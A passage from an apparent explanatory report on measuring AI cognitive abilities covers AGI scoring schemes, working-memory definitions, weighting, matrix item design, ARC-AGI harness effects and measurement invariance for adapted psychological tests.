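On the project's website, Hendrycks and colleagues give scores for only these two models. The reasoning scores are a poor guide to current systems. The team relates its induction and sorting-rule tests to the ARC-AGI series, in which a system must solve unfamiliar kinds of puzzle. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in that year's contest scored 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, up from 24.03% for the previous winner. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% on the interactive ARC-AGI-3, though with a special test setup. Those results can't be converted into points on the ten-component scale, because the ARC-AGI tests are not the same as the team's own.

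*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more basic difficulty that, although CHC theory was developed independently of AI, the choices about how to adapt its tests to machines and how to weight them were not made independently. Decades of research on people cannot show that an adapted item measures the same property in a machine, or that scores mean the same thing across different kinds of system. That would require evidence of measurement invariance, which means that test-takers of equal ability from different groups have the same chance of each score.

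### Google DeepMind's faculties and human baselines

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, draws on a wider range of work, including brain imaging and studies of patients. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing about and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and suppressing habitual responses). It adds two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the basic ones. It defines every faculty by what a system can do, regardless of how the system does it.

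In their protocol, evaluators first test the system on tasks that target each faculty. The tasks should be private, so that no model has trained on them, and should vary in format and in difficulty for people. An independent party should check both the tasks and the results. Next, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, the evaluators calculate the percentage of these people the system outperforms on each faculty, and plot the ten percentages as a profile.

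In a hypothetical sample of 400 adults, a system that outscored 300 of them on the memory tasks would be at the 75th percentile for memory. Percentiles give the faculties a common scale, which raw accuracies lack, but they depend on how tightly people's scores cluster. If most adults score between 90% and 95%, a few extra correct answers could move a system from near the bottom to near the top.

Burnell and colleagues show profiles only for hypothetical systems, and they acknowledge large gaps in the available tests. To help fill these gaps, Burnell and Kelly (2026), in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, announced a competition on Kaggle, a data science platform, with $200,000 in prizes. The competition was for tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, and the organisers promised results by June 1. According to nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000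 from DeepMind*, an entry that critics dismissed as AI-generated won one of the grand prizes. This is a trade blog's account of an accusation, and finding out whether the winning test measures the ability it names would still take the same validation as for any other test.

### The same ability under different headings

The two schemes each have ten headings, but they divide the abilities differently.

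| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction and induction | On-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning |
| Fluid reasoning | On-the-spot reasoning | Problem solving |
| Planning | On-the-spot reasoning | Executive functions |
| Understanding others' beliefs | On-the-spot reasoning | Social cognition |
| Working memory | A component of its own | Executive functions |
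| Factual knowledge | General knowledge | Memory |
| Speed | A component of its own | Measured separately |

A model that plans badly therefore loses points for reasoning under one scheme and for executive functions under the other. Researchers using different schemes could reach different conclusions about whether it is weak at reasoning, even with the same planning items and the same answers.

Burnell and colleagues exclude speed from their ten abilities because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Two copies of the same model could get different speed scores on different chips. Hendrycks and colleagues would count that difference towards each copy's intelligence, which seems hard to justify, although a user may care about it a great deal.

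### Working memory in a system that can reread

Benchmark builders disagree more deeply about working memory, because some doubt that it is a useful construct for models. Hendrycks and colleagues give it a tenth of the total score, and Burnell and colleagues include it as one of several executive functions. ADeLe's developers, whose scales rate how much of each ability an item demands, think it offers little insight into AI.

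A person who hears seven digits and has to say them backwards must hold them in memory, because the sound is gone. A language model's context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once, holds the instructions, the digits and whatever the model has written so far. All of this stays available while the model answers, so repeating the digits is more like copying from a page than remembering. Similarly, Burnell and colleagues argue that psychologists' distinction between short-term and long-term memory rests on mechanisms in the human brain that may not be relevant to AI.

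The term "working memory" could still refer to capacity, or how much text a model can use at once. Hendrycks and colleagues lean towards this meaning when they describe large context windows as working memory that developers use to make up for missing long-term storage. But capacity overlaps with reading comprehension. GPT-5 handles long documents better than GPT-4 did, and the team records this improvement under reading comprehension while giving both models full marks for textual working memory.

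Burnell and colleagues instead mean manipulating information internally to reach a goal, such as doing intermediate calculations while solving a problem. People are limited in how much of this they can do, and models plausibly are too, but the limit is hard to test if the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, much as a person might use a notepad.

Working memory could also mean keeping track of a situation that changes. A model that can reread the text still has to work out which values are current, because the old ones remain beside the new ones. The sceptics are probably right that repeating a short list reveals little about a language model, but their case is weaker for tracking changes, where a model can fail even with all the information in the text.

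GPT-5's score of 4 out of 10 for working memory shows why a benchmark builder has to pick one meaning of the term and keep to it. Text accounts for only 2 of the 10 points, and GPT-5 earned both. The other 8 involve sounds, images or video. One item asks the model to repeat some sentences with a sigh between them, another asks it to colour in a picture according to a key, and others are about films up to three hours long. The low score therefore does not necessarily show a serious weakness in holding information. GPT-4 could not process audio, so it could not earn the auditory points, however well it kept track of information. If the scores are used to support a claim about working memory, much of the difference between them is construct-irrelevant variance that comes from perception and from producing speech or pictures.

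### From a loose definition to an operational one

Two builders could both start from "holding information for a short time and updating it while pursuing a goal" and write tests with almost nothing in common. An operational definition says what the test-taker has to do, under what conditions, and how the answers become a score. For a builder who has settled on tracking changes, it might read as follows (an illustration, not a published definition):

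> Working memory for text is the ability to report the final state of a set of objects after a series of changes, when the prompt gives the starting state and every change in plain language. The model uses no external tools and does not write down intermediate states. Its score is the proportion of final states it reports correctly, calculated separately for each number of objects and each number of changes.

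The definition covers only text within a single context. Sounds and images have separate scores, so that an inability to process audio isn't mistaken for poor memory. The definition excludes finding one stated fact in a long document, which is part of reading, and remembering things from an earlier session, which is long-term storage. It also excludes specialist knowledge and difficult arithmetic, so the items should be about ordinary things.

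The ban on tools is more debatable. A model that can run programs could use code to keep track of the changes. Burnell and colleagues prefer to evaluate a system together with its built-in tools, because that is how people will use it. But they admit that a system with internet access can answer a test of historical knowledge by searching, and the test then no longer measures memory. Hendrycks and colleagues switch tools off when testing textual working memory. The builder should do the same here, and could then run the test again with tools to see how well the system will perform for users.

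Within this scope there are at least three sub-abilities: keeping track of the objects that a change leaves alone, replacing old values with new ones, and rearranging the whole set, such as by reversing a list. A simple item for the second might read: "Cup A holds a red ball, cup B a blue ball and cup C a green ball. Swap the balls in A and B. Then swap the balls in B and C. Which ball is in B?" The answer is green. A model that uses the starting state will answer blue, and one that stops after the first swap will answer red. The builder can also ask which ball was in B at the start. A model that gets this right but the main question wrong has read the starting state correctly but failed to update it.

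Whether to allow written notes matters as much as whether to allow tools. If the model may write "A blue, B red, C green" after the first swap, each later step requires only a small update. Scores with and without notes measure different abilities, and a builder who can obtain both should report both. The score should also have a narrow name, such as "tracking changes in text", so that someone who thinks working memory has to include images can see exactly where they disagree.

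### Abilities that human lists leave out

A list of abilities drawn from human psychology may miss abilities that only models have. Burnell and colleagues accept this and expect AI systems to develop abilities that do not fit their taxonomy. Some systems can already generate images directly or perceive their surroundings with lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

They added one ability specifically for models, text perception. People read by sight or touch, but a language model receives text as tokens, which are chunks of characters converted into numbers. This can cause problems such as trouble with spelling. A list of only human abilities can reveal such a problem but mislead people about its cause. Hendrycks and colleagues include a reading task from human tests in which the test-taker supplies the missing letter in "do_r". GPT-4 got no credit for working with letters, which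 they attribute partly to its difficulty identifying the characters within tokens. If a child failed the same task, a teacher would suspect a very different cause.

This omission matters more for some claims than for others. Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI by comparison with an adult, so their construct excludes abilities that no adult has. A regulator who wants to know everything a model can do needs a longer list of abilities. Looking for patterns in models' scores could help to extend the list, but only if someone has already included a test that requires the unfamiliar ability.

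### What the weights do to the total

Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights because they did not know which abilities matter most in AI. In people, tests of fluid reasoning strongly predict performance on other cognitive tests, but the same may not be true of models. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weighting is itself a strong claim that all ten components matter equally. He would give more weight to abilities central to general intelligence, judging this partly by how closely each one is related to g in people. His illustrative weights are 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 12% for reading and writing, 12% for working memory, 8% each for vision and hearing, 7% each for memory storage and retrieval, and 6% for speed.

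To apply them to GPT-5, multiply each weight by the share of the points that it earned, in the order of the table of scores:

0.9 × 13 + 1 × 12 + 1 × 13 + 0.7 × 14 + 0.4 × 12 + 0 × 7 + 0.4 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 63.9

Under Reynolds's weights, GPT-5's score rises from 57 to about 64 and GPT-4's from 27 to about 30, although neither model has answered anything differently. One of Reynolds's main complaints is that a model with no long-term storage can still get a respectable total, but his weights make this easier. They reduce storage from 10% to 7% of the total, so GPT-5 loses fewer points for having none.

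No set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead, because GPT-5 did at least as well on every component. Weights can change the order when each model beats the other on at least one component. Suppose model C scores 8 on reasoning and 2 on storage, while model D scores 5 and 6. With equal weights, D leads 5.5 to 5. If reasoning counts twice as much as storage, as it does for Reynolds, C scores (2 × 8 + 2) / 3 = 6 and D scores (2 × 5 + 6) / 3 ≈ 5.3, so C leads.

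Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to ordinary averages because they let a strength make up for a gap. One alternative is the geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product. Scores of 9 and 1 have an ordinary average of 5 but a geometric mean of 3, while two scores of 5 give 5 either way. Fourati combines averages that differ in how much a gap lowers the result. The combined figure is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4.

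This method also involves arbitrary choices. A single score of zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth and gets 16% for GPT-5. Replacing them with one ten-thousandth would have given about 25%. Fourati also points out that GPT-5 scored between 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, which is much closer to the combined figure of 24% than to the ordinary average. But percentages from different tests have no common unit, so the resemblance is weak evidence.

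Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total can hide a critical failure, and recommend also reporting the profile of scores. A clinic that needed a system to follow patients over several months would learn more from GPT-5's score of zero for storage than from a total of 24, 57 or 64.

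## Writing items that isolate one ability, with fluid reasoning as the example

Once builders have an operational definition, they need items that require the ability it describes and as little else as possible. This is difficult for fluid reasoning, because any new problem also requires the test-taker to read it, keep track of its parts and answer in some form. New problems also don't stay new, because a puzzle written last year may have thousands of imitations in this year's training data.

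### Working backwards from the claim

Robert Mislevy, Linda Steinberg and Russell Almond developed a method called evidence-centred design at the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation. Test developers who use it start with the claim that they want the score to support. They decide what they would have to see a test-taker do before they believed the claim, and then write items that give the test-taker a chance to do it. For fluid reasoning, a builder might go through these steps:

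1. State the claim: the model can work out rules that nobody has told it and apply several of them together.
2. Name the behaviour that would be evidence: the model completes patterns whose missing part depends only on those rules.
3. List the features that should make an item harder, such as the number of rules, and the features that should make no difference, such as which shapes appear.
4. Generate items in which all these features vary independently.
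5. Add control items that make the same incidental demands but do not require the model to find a rule.

Liu, Blodgett and colleagues adapted the method to language benchmarks in *ECBD* (2024). Under their framework, developers describe and justify each design decision, including which capability they mean to measure and how a model's responses count as evidence of it. They applied it to the well-known benchmarks BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM and found common design and documentation practices that could threaten validity.

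### Building a matrix item

A matrix item is a grid of figures with one cell missing. Suppose the builder picks three rules for an item. Each cell has one more shape than the cell to its left, each row has one cell of circles, one of squares and one of triangles, and all the cells in a row have the same shading.

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 white circle | 2 white squares | 3 white triangles |
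| 1 grey square | 2 grey triangles | 3 grey circles |
| 1 black triangle | 2 black circles | ? |

The missing cell has three black squares. The builder writes three wrong options that each break one rule: two black squares (number), three black circles (shape) and three grey squares (shading). A model that picks the grey squares has probably worked out the number and shape rules but not the shading rule.

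A model could find the right answer among these four options without looking at the grid. Three of the four have three shapes, three are black and three are squares, so a model that picked the option with the most common features would always be right. The builder can prevent this by offering every combination of the right and wrong values.

| Option | Rules it breaks |
|---|---|
| 3 black squares | None |
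| 2 black squares | Number |
| 3 black circles | Shape |
| 3 grey squares | Shading |
| 2 black circles | Number and shape |
| 2 grey squares | Number and shading |
| 3 grey circles | Shape and shading |
| 2 grey circles | All three |

Each value now appears in four of the eight options, so none stands out. The longer list also helps the builder detect copying, since the option with two black circles repeats the cell to the left of the gap and the option with three grey circles repeats the cell above it. To check for other shortcuts, the builder can show a model the options without the grid. If there are none, the model should answer about one in eight items correctly.

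A program can generate many versions of this item. With ten shapes and six shadings, there are 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices of three shapes and 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 of three shadings, which makes 86,400 versions. This stops a model from memorising particular answers. But every version uses the same three rules, so a model trained on a few hundred versions could learn the template. The items would then measure practice at one kind of puzzle. A builder who wants to claim that they measure fluid reasoning must therefore also keep some kinds of rule private.

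### Recording what each item needs

A Q-matrix is a table of which abilities each item needs, with a 1 where the builder thinks the item needs an ability and a 0 where it doesn't. A small one for this test might look like this:

| Item | Reading the grid | Finding rules | Applying several rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say what is in the bottom-left cell | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One-rule puzzle | 1 | 1 | 0 |
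| Three-rule puzzle with the rules stated | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Three-rule puzzle | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Stating the rules in the prompt removes only the need to find them. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model solves 95% of the three-rule puzzles when the prompt states the rules and 50% when it doesn't. Its weakness is then probably finding the rules. If the figures were 55% and 50%, most of its errors would come from misreading the grid or misapplying the rules, and the question about the bottom-left cell would help to show which.

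The entries in a Q-matrix are hypotheses. A builder may think that a puzzle needs three rules when a model can solve it with one. Test results might reveal the mistake, but even careful inspection of the table won't.

### Predicting which items will be hard

If the number of rules is what makes these puzzles hard, the builder should be able to predict difficulty before running any model. Suppose that earlier trials gave this formula (the numbers are invented):

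difficulty = −1.0 + 0.9 × number of rules

The one-parameter model from item response theory then turns each difficulty into a chance of success. For a model with ability 1:

| Rules | Difficulty | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 1.7 | 0.33 |

These figures assume that the model writes its own answer. If it chooses from eight options, it can also guess, which raises its chance of answering a three-rule puzzle correctly to about 1/8 + 7/8 × 0.33, or 0.41.

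Suppose the model writes its own answers and solves 55% of the puzzles at every level. A success rate of 0.55 means that ability is 0.2 above difficulty, so the one-rule puzzles imply an ability of 0.1, the two-rule puzzles 1.0 and the three-rule puzzles 1.9. These estimates should match if the puzzles measure the same ability, so something is wrong with the account of what they measure. The model may be using a shortcut that works equally well however many rules there are. It may be misreading 45% of the grids and solving all the others. Or the formula may come from trials with people, for whom three rules are harder than one, while the number of rules makes no difference to the model.

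Control items help to choose between these explanations. If the model reads single cells almost perfectly, misreading is unlikely. A score of 98% at every level would be less troubling, because the puzzles might be too easy to test the formula on that model.

The builder should also check whether features that are supposed to make no difference change the success rate. If success falls from 75% to 50% when stars replace circles, the score depends partly on recognising stars. Such experiments come close to the causal evidence that Borsboom and colleagues wanted.

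### Mind's Eye

Sinha, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Mind's Eye*, follow much of this procedure for models that take images as well as text. They divide visual fluid reasoning into three operations. Abstraction is finding a pattern that several pictures share, as when five of six figures have a property and the test-taker must find the exception. Relation is matching the parts of one picture to the parts of another. Transformation is working out what a shape will look like once it is rotated or folded. *Mind's Eye* has eight tasks with 100 multiple-choice items each.

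A program draws the items and varies features that should affect difficulty, such as the angle of rotation or the number of folds, independently of colour and layout. Some wrong options correspond to a specific mistake. In the rotation task, for example, a wrong option may be a mirror image of the correct one.

The Mind's Eye Q-matrix breaks the three operations into six narrower skills. Only the paper-folding task is marked for folding, so nobody can separate a model's skill at folding from its skill at that one kind of picture. Another task asks which solid a flat net would make, which also seems to require folding, but the matrix marks it only for composition. The matrix also has no column for seeing the picture correctly.

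Thirty adults averaged about 80%. The models date mostly from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are out of date. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the three commercial models, averaging 33% across the eight tasks, where guessing would give about 23%. OpenAI's o3 got only 11% on a task where guessing would give 25%. Something besides a lack of ability must explain a score that far below chance, possibly that the scoring system failed to read some answers.

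The wrong options were more informative about people than about models. People's errors on paper folding clustered on the option designed to resemble the right answer. Models' errors on paper folding and rotation were spread about evenly over the wrong options, as expected from guessing.

Sinha and colleagues also report that people did much worse on hard items than on easy ones, while models scored between 20% and 45% at every level. They conclude that the models lack the basic visual operations rather than merely struggling with complexity. But they labelled an item easy if all five people who tried it got it right, and hard if at most one did, so the decline in human scores follows from the labels. The labels are also inconsistent with the human average, because with 32% of items easy, 45% medium and 23% hard, people could average at most 0.32 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.23 × 0.2, or about 73%.

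A better test uses a feature that the program controls. The designers treat rotation about several axes as harder than rotation about one. A small Qwen model solved 30% of the one-axis items, 31% of the two-axis items and 39% of the three-axis items. Accuracy didn't fall as predicted, though the groups are small enough that the rise could be chance. All three scores are also close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This pattern would appear whether the model can't rotate the shapes or can't make them out.

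The researchers tested the same Qwen model at two image resolutions and found no significant difference. This makes blurry pictures an unlikely explanation, but a model can still misperceive a sharp picture. The researchers acknowledge that their tasks are proxies for broader visual thinking and that they can't rule out every shortcut.

### ARC-AGI

In 2019, François Chollet introduced the best-known test of fluid reasoning in AI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now ARC-AGI), and based it on a definition of intelligence. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it already knows and how much it has practiced. A program that plays superb chess after millions of practice games is highly skilled, but its chess rating is poor evidence of how quickly it would learn another game.

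To compare people and machines fairly, Chollet wanted puzzles that rely only on "core knowledge" of objects, numbers, actions and basic geometry, which some developmental psychologists think humans have from very early in life. Each ARC task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, the rule is that a blue square slides right until it touches a red line.

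ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps this format but often requires several rules at once, or rules that depend on context. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) reports that people solve a randomly chosen task 66% of the time. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of turn-based games without instructions. According to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the series, the games test whether a player can explore, build a model of how the game works, set goals, and plan and carry out a route to them.

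The construct therefore changed along with the format. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two versions as tests of "passive fluid intelligence" and the third as a test of adapting to new interactive environments. Burnell and colleagues' scheme treats planning as separate from reasoning. Score gains on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 are evidence about overlapping but different abilities.

Scores on both ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 have risen very fast. In the ARC-AGI-2 contest, they rose from 24% to 91.25% in a year. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on the earlier contest, reports that the 24% entry cost 20 cents per task. In May, Kamradt (2026) reported in *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* that the two models scored 0.43% and 0.18%. By December several models were above 95%, but only in one of two test setups. With the standard harness (the software that connects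 a model to the game), a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. A provider adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning from one request to the next.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | Not reported |

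The figures for the last three models come from Faisal. The two setups use the same games and differ in one demand. Gemini 4 Argon trails GPT-6.2 Astra by about 20 points with the standard harness and by 2.5 with the adapter. Scores near 100% leave little room for differences, but much of the 20-point gap probably reflects how well each model performs without its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize reasonably uses the standard harness to compare companies' models on equal terms, but the adapter scores are better evidence of how well a model works out unfamiliar rules.

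OpenAI found this problem because it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics, did so badly at simple puzzle games (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). Keeping the model's reasoning and letting it compress long histories tripled its score. A result that contradicted the expected network of results had led the testers to look for a fault in the test, a method Cronbach and Meehl would have recognised.

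### Whether the puzzles measure fluid reasoning

Arkoudas and Batzoglou object that nobody has shown that ARC measures fluid reasoning. ARC resembles Raven's matrices, which psychologists have validated on people, but two tasks can look alike and differ in what makes them hard. They might require different amounts of visual search or working memory, or one might have a more familiar format. Raven's asks the test-taker to recognise the right answer among several options, whereas ARC requires them to construct a grid, which involves a heavier search. Chollet himself acknowledged in 2019 that there was no evidence linking ARC scores to fluid reasoning in people, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou know of none since.

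They also argue that ARC covers too little. In CHC theory, fluid reasoning includes deduction and quantitative reasoning as well as the induction that grid puzzles require. Much of human reasoning also depends on language, which ARC leaves out. A perfect score would therefore be stronger evidence of visual induction than of reasoning in general.

Perception may explain some of the early failures. Arkoudas and Batzoglou cite 2026 experiments by Wang and colleagues (not the team behind the psychometrics proposal), who had one model describe the grids in words and another reason from the description. Using a better model for the descriptions improved the results significantly, even with the same reasoning model. In a manual analysis, about 80% of failures were due to perception, so the low scores had exaggerated the gap in reasoning between people and models.

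A high score may reflect search or familiarity rather than fluid reasoning. A solver can write many small programs, test each on the example grids and keep whichever fits. Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built such a solver with no neural network, and it solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks using about 30 seconds of computing per task. They see this as evidence that symbolic systems can have some fluid intelligence, but it could equally show that a well-guided search can solve about an eighth of those tasks. The strongest contest entries also write code. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.22 on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, with agents that build and test programs in separate workspaces.

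Arkoudas and Batzoglou think that such solvers bring language and learned knowledge back in, because the models behind them were trained on huge amounts of Python. This is a fair point about core knowledge, but writing a program doesn't by itself mean that a model has avoided reasoning. Someone who writes the right rule in Python has still found it. The number of wrong rules they tried first is what matters, and a plain accuracy score doesn't measure it.

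ARC's designers partly address this by measuring efficiency. ARC Prize plots scores against the cost per task and limits competition entries to $50 of computing for 120 tasks, which rules out unlimited search. ARC-AGI-3 also counts moves, and ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer than the median human tester on 96% of levels, a result that blind trial and error would be unlikely to produce. But Chollet wanted test-takers to need only "a human-sized amount of practice time or training data", and neither the cost per task nor the number of moves accounts for what a model learned in training.

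ARC Prize also describes its aim more modestly than the word "intelligence" suggests. It says the series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and a system that can learn any human skill as efficiently as a person. A test can reveal such a gap without being a pure measure of fluid reasoning, since it only has to contain things that people can do and models can't. This defence worked well while models scored below 1%, but it helps much less in interpreting a score of 100%, which shows that these particular games no longer reveal a gap. The foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says will test the invention of new ideas and should appear in early 2027.

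ARC's critics have not met their own standard either. Arkoudas and Batzoglou present a rival benchmark of proofs in formal logic and say it requires fluid intelligence because its problems are abstract and need no outside knowledge. They, too, infer what the items measure from what the items look like. Models are trained on many logic textbooks, so they may solve these problems using learned knowledge.

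Researchers could address the dispute about ARC by giving several hundred adults ARC puzzles, Raven's matrices, a verbal deduction test, a working memory test and a visual search task. If ARC scores correlated 0.7 with Raven's and with verbal deduction but only 0.3 with visual search (invented figures), the designers would have good evidence that ARC measures fluid reasoning in people. If the correlation with visual search were the highest, the critics would be right about what makes the puzzles hard. Researchers would still need control items for models, because a machine may need only a good search to solve a puzzle that people must reason to solve.

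## Adapting human tests of working memory and flexible thinking

Psychologists have spent decades validating some tests of memory and reasoning, and benchmark builders can save a lot of work by borrowing one. But the evidence behind such a test shows which items people tend to get right together and what else high-scoring people are good at. A language model may solve the same items in a different way, in which case the human evidence is not a reliable basis for interpreting the model's score.

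### Measurement invariance

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the standard formal definition of measurement invariance, which covers traits such as personality as well as abilities:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

Here X is the score on an item, ξ is the test-taker's level of the trait, g is the group, and F is the distribution of scores. Someone who knows a test-taker's level of the trait can't predict the score any better by learning which group they belong to.

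In the one-parameter model from item response theory, invariance means that an item is equally difficult for people and for language models. A matrix puzzle could break this condition in the same way as the word problems that became harder for one language model when it had to answer in JSON. If language models receive the grid as a string of characters, the puzzle may be harder for them than for people who see a picture. An analyst who used the difficulty estimated from people's answers for both groups would then underestimate the language models' ability.

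Personality questionnaires designed for people can clearly fail when given to language models. Wang and colleagues report that reversing the order of the questions can substantially change a model's answers, though it would make little difference to people. In an invented example, a person and a model both agree with "I am talkative" 70% of the time in the usual order. In reverse order, the person still agrees 70% of the time, but the model agrees only 40% of the time. Something other than talkativeness must be affecting the model's answers but not the person's. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) lists further failures from earlier studies. Models agreed with both statements and their opposites, refused to answer about 30% of the time, and scored 5–20% differently on translations of the same item.

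Researchers can also compare how strongly each item reflects the trait. Sühr and colleagues write the score on item i as

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

where α is a constant, ε is noise and λ is the item's loading, or how much the score changes with the trait. One questionnaire item describes a person who "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" and is meant to measure open-mindedness. Its loading was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in 100 runs of GPT-4. Squaring the loadings gives the share of the differences in answers that open-mindedness explains, which is 36% for the people and about 6% for GPT-4.

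The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The 470 people differed in open-mindedness, but the 100 runs came from one model with the same settings, so there may have been no differences in the trait for the item to detect. GPT-4 gave the same answer every time on 18 of the 60 items. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating one model as a population is debatable. Treating each model as an individual instead would require deciding what counts as a representative sample of models.

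### Whether to replace human tests or revalidate them

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop using human tests on AI and develop AI-specific ones. They compare the current practice to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm, where a reading of 0 would not mean that the robot was dead. Even if a trait exists in models, the test's factor loadings and norms come from people and may be wrong for models. The trait may also describe models poorly, because psychologists devised it to summarise how people differ.

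A human-looking score on a personality questionnaire proves little. People's average scores are often near the middle of a 1-to-5 scale, and a model that chose the same option every time would also score near the middle, because the questionnaires include reversed items, where agreeing lowers the score.

Chollet had raised a different objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Developers can look at a human intelligence test, work out the general solution themselves and write it into a program. He wanted to use the principles of psychometrics to build new tests.

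In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) checked human tests of sexism, racism and morality on 17 models. The scores did not match how the models behaved in realistic tasks, and some correlated negatively with behaviour. They conclude that researchers should not apply such tests to models without adapting them, and should evaluate the tests on models before interpreting the scores. Wang and colleagues likewise expect researchers to adapt some human tests and write some new ones.

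These positions are closer than the slogan "stop evaluating AI with human tests" suggests. Sühr and colleagues would accept a human construct if there were substantial evidence that it applied to models, and the defenders of adapted tests agree that such evidence is necessary. They differ mainly on whether to start from human tests or develop new ones. New tests need validation too, because models' descriptions of themselves on the test made for language models did not match their behaviour.

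Most of the evidence against using human tests on language models comes from questionnaires about personality and attitudes, which have no wrong answers and only require a model to describe itself. Ability tests, such as memory tasks, have right answers, so a high score at least shows that the model can do the task, even before anyone has revalidated the test for models. Researchers need more evidence to interpret a score on a memory task as a measure of working memory.

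### The three NeuroCognition tests

Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests for their NeuroCognition benchmark and gave them to ten models, most from 2025. Each test has text and image versions.

The first test is Raven's matrices, with 140 picture puzzles from an existing dataset and 200 text puzzles. In the text puzzles, each cell of the grid is a string of characters, and a rule might be that each string has two more vowels than the one before. The score is the proportion of correct answers. When a model writes its own answer, a program accepts any string that obeys all the rules.

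In the spatial working memory test, the player opens boxes to find a hidden token. Each time the player finds it, it moves to a box that has not held it before. The easy version has eight boxes and one token. The hard version has twelve boxes and two kinds of token, so there are 24 finds to make in at most 144 guesses. There are three kinds of avoidable error: opening a box that has already yielded all its tokens, reopening a box that was empty and can't have changed since, and naming a box that doesn't exist. The score is

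S = (tokens found / tokens required) × (1 − errors / valid guesses)

In the hard text version, OpenAI's o4-mini found all 24 tokens and made an average of 15 errors in about 79 guesses. Its score was therefore 24/24 × (1 − 15/79), or 0.81. If it had made errors at the same rate but found only 18 tokens, it would have scored 0.75 × 0.81, or about 0.61.

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test measures cognitive flexibility, the ability to notice that a rule has changed and adapt. The player matches a card to one of four others by colour, shape or number, and learns only whether each match was right. After five correct matches in a row, the rule changes without warning. The hard version adds background colour as a fourth possible rule. Each rule is scored 5/g if the player completes it in g guesses, and 0 if the player doesn't complete it. The final score is the average over all the rules.

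Even a perfect player rarely scores 1 on the card test, because after the rule changes, the player usually wrongly tries the old rule once. With three possible rules, completing the new one then typically takes six or seven guesses, which earn 0.83 or 0.71. GPT-5's scores of 0.85 on the easy text version and 0.82 on the hard one are therefore about as good as a perfect player's. This means the test can't rank strong models, though it can still identify weak ones such as Qwen3-VL, which scored 0.23 on the easy text version. On 73% of the turns where feedback had already ruled something out, Qwen3-VL went back to a rule that could not be right.

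### What remains of working memory when the history is supplied

In the original spatial test, players must remember which boxes they have opened. A language model has no memory between requests, so Haznitrama and colleagues give it the full history of moves on every turn. They argue that working memory has two parts, maintenance (holding information) and manipulation (selecting, updating and acting on it). The history removes the need for maintenance and leaves manipulation, which they consider the same underlying ability without the memory component.

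They tested this account by giving 11 people the spatial test with and without the history. The average score was 0.90 without it and 0.98 with it. On the hard text version, the average rose from 0.84 to 0.97. All the participants found the test easier with the history and blamed their errors on forgetting boxes.

This supports the researchers' account of the task but undermines the claim that the adapted test measures the same ability. If people make almost no errors once they can see the history, most of the differences between people on the original test came from how well they held information in memory. Clinicians value the original because, for example, it helps identify people at risk of psychosis. The evidence for that use comes from a test that required memory, so it does not carry over to a version that removes this requirement.

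The adapted test covers only the updating part of working memory. "Tracking the state of a search from a written record" would be an accurate name. The ability is still worth measuring because an agent needs it throughout a long task.

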